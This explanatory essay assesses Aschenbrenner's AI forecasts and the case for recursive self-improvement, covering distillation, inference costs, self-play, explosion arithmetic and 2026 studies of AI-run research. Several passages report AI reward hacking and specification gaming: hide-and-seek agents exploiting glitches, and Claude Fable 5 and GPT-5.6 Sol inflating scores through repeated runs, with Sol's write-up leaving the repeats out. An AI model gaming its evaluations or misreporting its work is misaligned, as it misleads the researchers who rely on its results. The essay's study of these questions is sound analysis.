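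Aschenbrenner's main forecast, AGI by the end of 2027, still had a year to run in December 2026, but some of his others were already easier to judge. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essays stronger on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that models would use more computing while producing answers. Reasoning models do this, and the first of them appeared after the essays.

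Aschenbrenner did worse at predicting governments, whose decisions are harder to extrapolate than trends in computing power. Washington has not taken over the leading labs, and Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Dubach also thinks that research on deceptive behaviour by AI undermines Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety.

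*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (Edison, 2026) graded eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions in June 2026. Edison judged three to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. These are one person's verdicts, and Edison says the post is probably more than 30% AI-generated.

The clear miss in "Situational Awareness" was its prediction that open-source models would fade as the leading labs kept their methods secret. This also weakens the case for locking down the labs, since a rival doesn't need to steal what it can download or work out for itself. Roth showed some of the evidence in the same video in which he praised Aschenbrenner. He featured DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model that, according to Video Highlight, solved nearly 40% of a set of hard maths problems when its best competitor solved 23%, and cost a tenth as much to train as a comparable Llama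 model.

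## How does he think AI could improve itself into superintelligence?

In Aschenbrenner's account, the intelligence explosion begins once AI can do an AI researcher's job. Most of Roth's *Researchers STUNNED* is about using one model's solutions to train the next, which labs could already do in January 2025. Its main argument comes from Gwern's comment on the forum LessWrong. Judging by Video Highlight's summary, Roth went through the comment point by point and added examples, including models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek and an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment.

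### How one model trains the next

Gwern argued that much of the point of building o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was to "generate training data for the next model". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the passage on his blog on 16 January.

Suppose o1 solves a hard problem only once in a thousand attempts, which is little use to someone who needs the answer today. If the lab can tell which attempt succeeded, it can remove the dead ends and keep a clean worked solution. It then trains the next model, o3, on many such solutions, and o3 learns to quickly solve problems that took o1 a long search. o3 can then attempt harder problems, and its successes help train its successor. The lab can also pass the skill on to smaller, cheaper models by training them on the larger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

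Gwern also guessed that people at OpenAI believed this loop had become recursive self-improvement, and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research. After the comment caused a stir, Gwern added that he personally did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He thought the new training might raise test scores once, with progress then returning to its ordinary pace, unless the skills carried over to very different problems. Video Highlight's summary leaves out this caveat, which Gwern may have added after Roth made the video.

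Roth's example of the loop is DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek used outputs from its reasoning model, R1, to teach V3 habits such as checking its own work. V3's lead over its best competitor in mathematics doesn't show how much R1 contributed, because V3 and that competitor differed in many other ways. Measuring R1's contribution would require comparing V3 with a version trained without R1's outputs.

The summary also suggests that each generation could teach the next indefinitely. Distillation alone can't do that, because it mostly gives the student abilities the teacher already has. New abilities have to come from the search for solutions.

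### Why more search isn't enough

Searching for longer gets expensive quickly. Gwern was replying to a LessWrong post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, which put the cost of running o3 at full power at about $3,000 for a single task on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The post also notes that each tenfold increase in computing power added about the same number of points to o1's score on a difficult maths competition. If ten times the computing power adds 10 points, adding 30 points takes a thousand times as much. The post says these costs were falling about tenfold a year, which would pay for only one more tenfold increase in computing power each year.

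Roth's video includes Gwern's conclusion that a lab soon does better by building a smarter model than by letting the old one search longer. Early chess computers, for example, could examine far more positions than a grandmaster but still lost, because they spent most of their effort on bad moves. A lab gets a more lasting benefit from an expensive search than a customer, who gets one answer, because the lab can train its next model on the results.

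The video also shows a chart on which AI progress turns almost vertical when reasoning models arrive. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* quotes a more ordinary explanation for such jumps from Dario Amodei. Labs had spent so little on this kind of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A lab that already spends $1 billion needs another $9 billion for the same tenfold increase. Progress from a cheap new method would look steep at first whether or not the method led to superintelligence.

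### The lessons from games

The video's main analogy is AlphaGo's self-play. The program played against copies of itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. Gwern compared OpenAI's progress from one reasoning model to the next with AlphaGo's steadily rising Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results. The finished program also needed little computing power to run, because it had learned to judge moves so well that it needed to look only a few moves ahead.

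Gwern also recommended a 2021 study by Andy Jones, who trained programs by self-play on boards of different sizes. According to Video Highlight, more computing power brought the programs closer to perfect play, and larger boards needed more of it. The video then extends the idea to organisations such as hospitals, where similar training might find the best way to run them.

In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, simulated agents first moved at random and received simple rewards for hiding or finding. The seekers learned to chase, and the hiders learned to build shelters. Eventually, agents began to exploit glitches in the simulator's physics.

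The hide-and-seek experiment shows that agents can discover strategies nobody taught them, but also that they learn whatever earns the reward, including ways to exploit a mistake in the rules. Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher whom Roth cites, spoke of powerful learning algorithms meeting "unhackable" environments, but the agents could hack hide-and-seek. Current models also game their tasks. The LessWrong post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models at making a small image-recognition network train faster. It found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best both at the task and at gaming it.

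### When nobody can mark the answer

All these games have clear results, as do many problems in mathematics and programming. Running a hospital doesn't, because managers have to weigh survival, waiting times, cost and staff exhaustion, and some effects of a decision take years to appear. A lab could write a formula that combines these factors, but the AI would then learn to maximise the formula, whether or not that improved the hospital.

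One example of this problem in the video is World of Bits, an early project to build agents that could use a computer for tasks such as booking flights. Part of the difficulty was defining the goal clearly enough that an agent wouldn't fall for a scam or make a poor choice. Language models have since given agents much of the general knowledge they lacked, but someone still has to define a good booking.

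AI research includes work that is easy to score, such as making a program run faster, and work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research question. A good choice of question may take months to show results, and the researcher rarely learns what the rejected alternatives would have produced.

METR tested this difference in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On tasks that a computer can check, some abilities were still improving exponentially. So far, the skills have carried over only partly, as Gwern worried.

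### When does improvement become an explosion?

Even if AI could do every part of AI research, an intelligence explosion would not automatically follow. Forethought studies a "software intelligence explosion", which needs no extra chips, and says it depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

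A simple example shows how much depends on the balance. Suppose AI does all the research, and each round doubles both the AI's ability and the speed of research. The first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Each needs 2 times the work | Each needs 3 times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
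| Third | 6.8 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 12 months | 40.5 months |

Each figure is the previous time multiplied by the growth in work and divided by two, since research now goes twice as fast. When the work grows by less than a factor of two, each doubling takes less time than the last. In the 1.5 case, an endless series of doublings would fit into four years, although a real process would reach some limit first. When the work triples, progress slows down even though AI is helping enormously. Without any speed-up, the fourth doubling in that column would take 27 years.

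A shortage of chips can change the result. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Doubling the research work with the same chips then makes research only about 1.4 times faster (the square root of two). The times in the 1.5 column become 12, 12.7, 13.5 and 14.3 months, and the explosion doesn't happen unless the lab keeps adding chips.

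### Can AI do the research?

Roth made his argument before anyone had tried the 2026 models on whole research projects, and he does not appear to have returned to it in any 2026 video. Two experiments that year tested whether AI could do the open-ended part of research.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

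Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its technique made training much slower, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs in the hope of a lucky one. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model), while Sol's write-up didn't mention them. A lab that used such results in the next round of training without checking them would teach its models to cheat.

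The models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the paper's method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

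Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when the data given to a model have changed. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers on a conference scale from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

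The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. They proposed sensible ideas, some close to the original authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats but kept their approach.

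Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But a second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Those AI reviews suggest one way Roth's loop might spread beyond mathematics and code. If AI could reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could use its verdicts as the reward in training. The AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, and Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether AI can judge research reliably. One of the outside AI reviewers also recommended accepting early drafts.

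### What AI already contributes

AI does a large part of the work inside the labs. The podcaster Emily Laird notes in *What is recursive self-improvement?* that Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol do the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Roth described something close to this, in which one model trains another.

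The Decoder also reports Anthropic's estimate that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work. Because decisions vary greatly in importance, this figure doesn't show how close the work is to full automation. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents handled hundreds of small choices well but ruined their papers with a few large ones. Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement had not been achieved. It thought AI would most likely keep speeding up software engineering while people stayed in charge of research, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

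Mathematics shows how far AI can get when a computer can check its work. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in the theory of quantum computing, on the third day of its run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the proof. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems its developers had set. The proof was a real discovery, though people had already chosen the question.

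AI has also improved the software that other AI runs on. The LessWrong post *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that beat the best human versions of one piece of chip code by more than 15%. The experts who set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The post's example of a deeper advance is Muon, a human-invented training method that cut the time to train a small language model by 21%.

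Small improvements can add up. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team with access to internal data looked for their combined effect. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central argument.

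The doubling is also hard to see from outside because some models are not released. Gwern had suggested that the public might never see the intermediate ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest one sudden jump followed by a return to the old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration much clearer.

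A doubling of progress also implies that AI is increasing research work far more than twofold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates that doubling progress would at first take a four- to ninefold increase in research work, and perhaps tenfold by now, because the easier ideas are running out faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But in the same model, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old pace.
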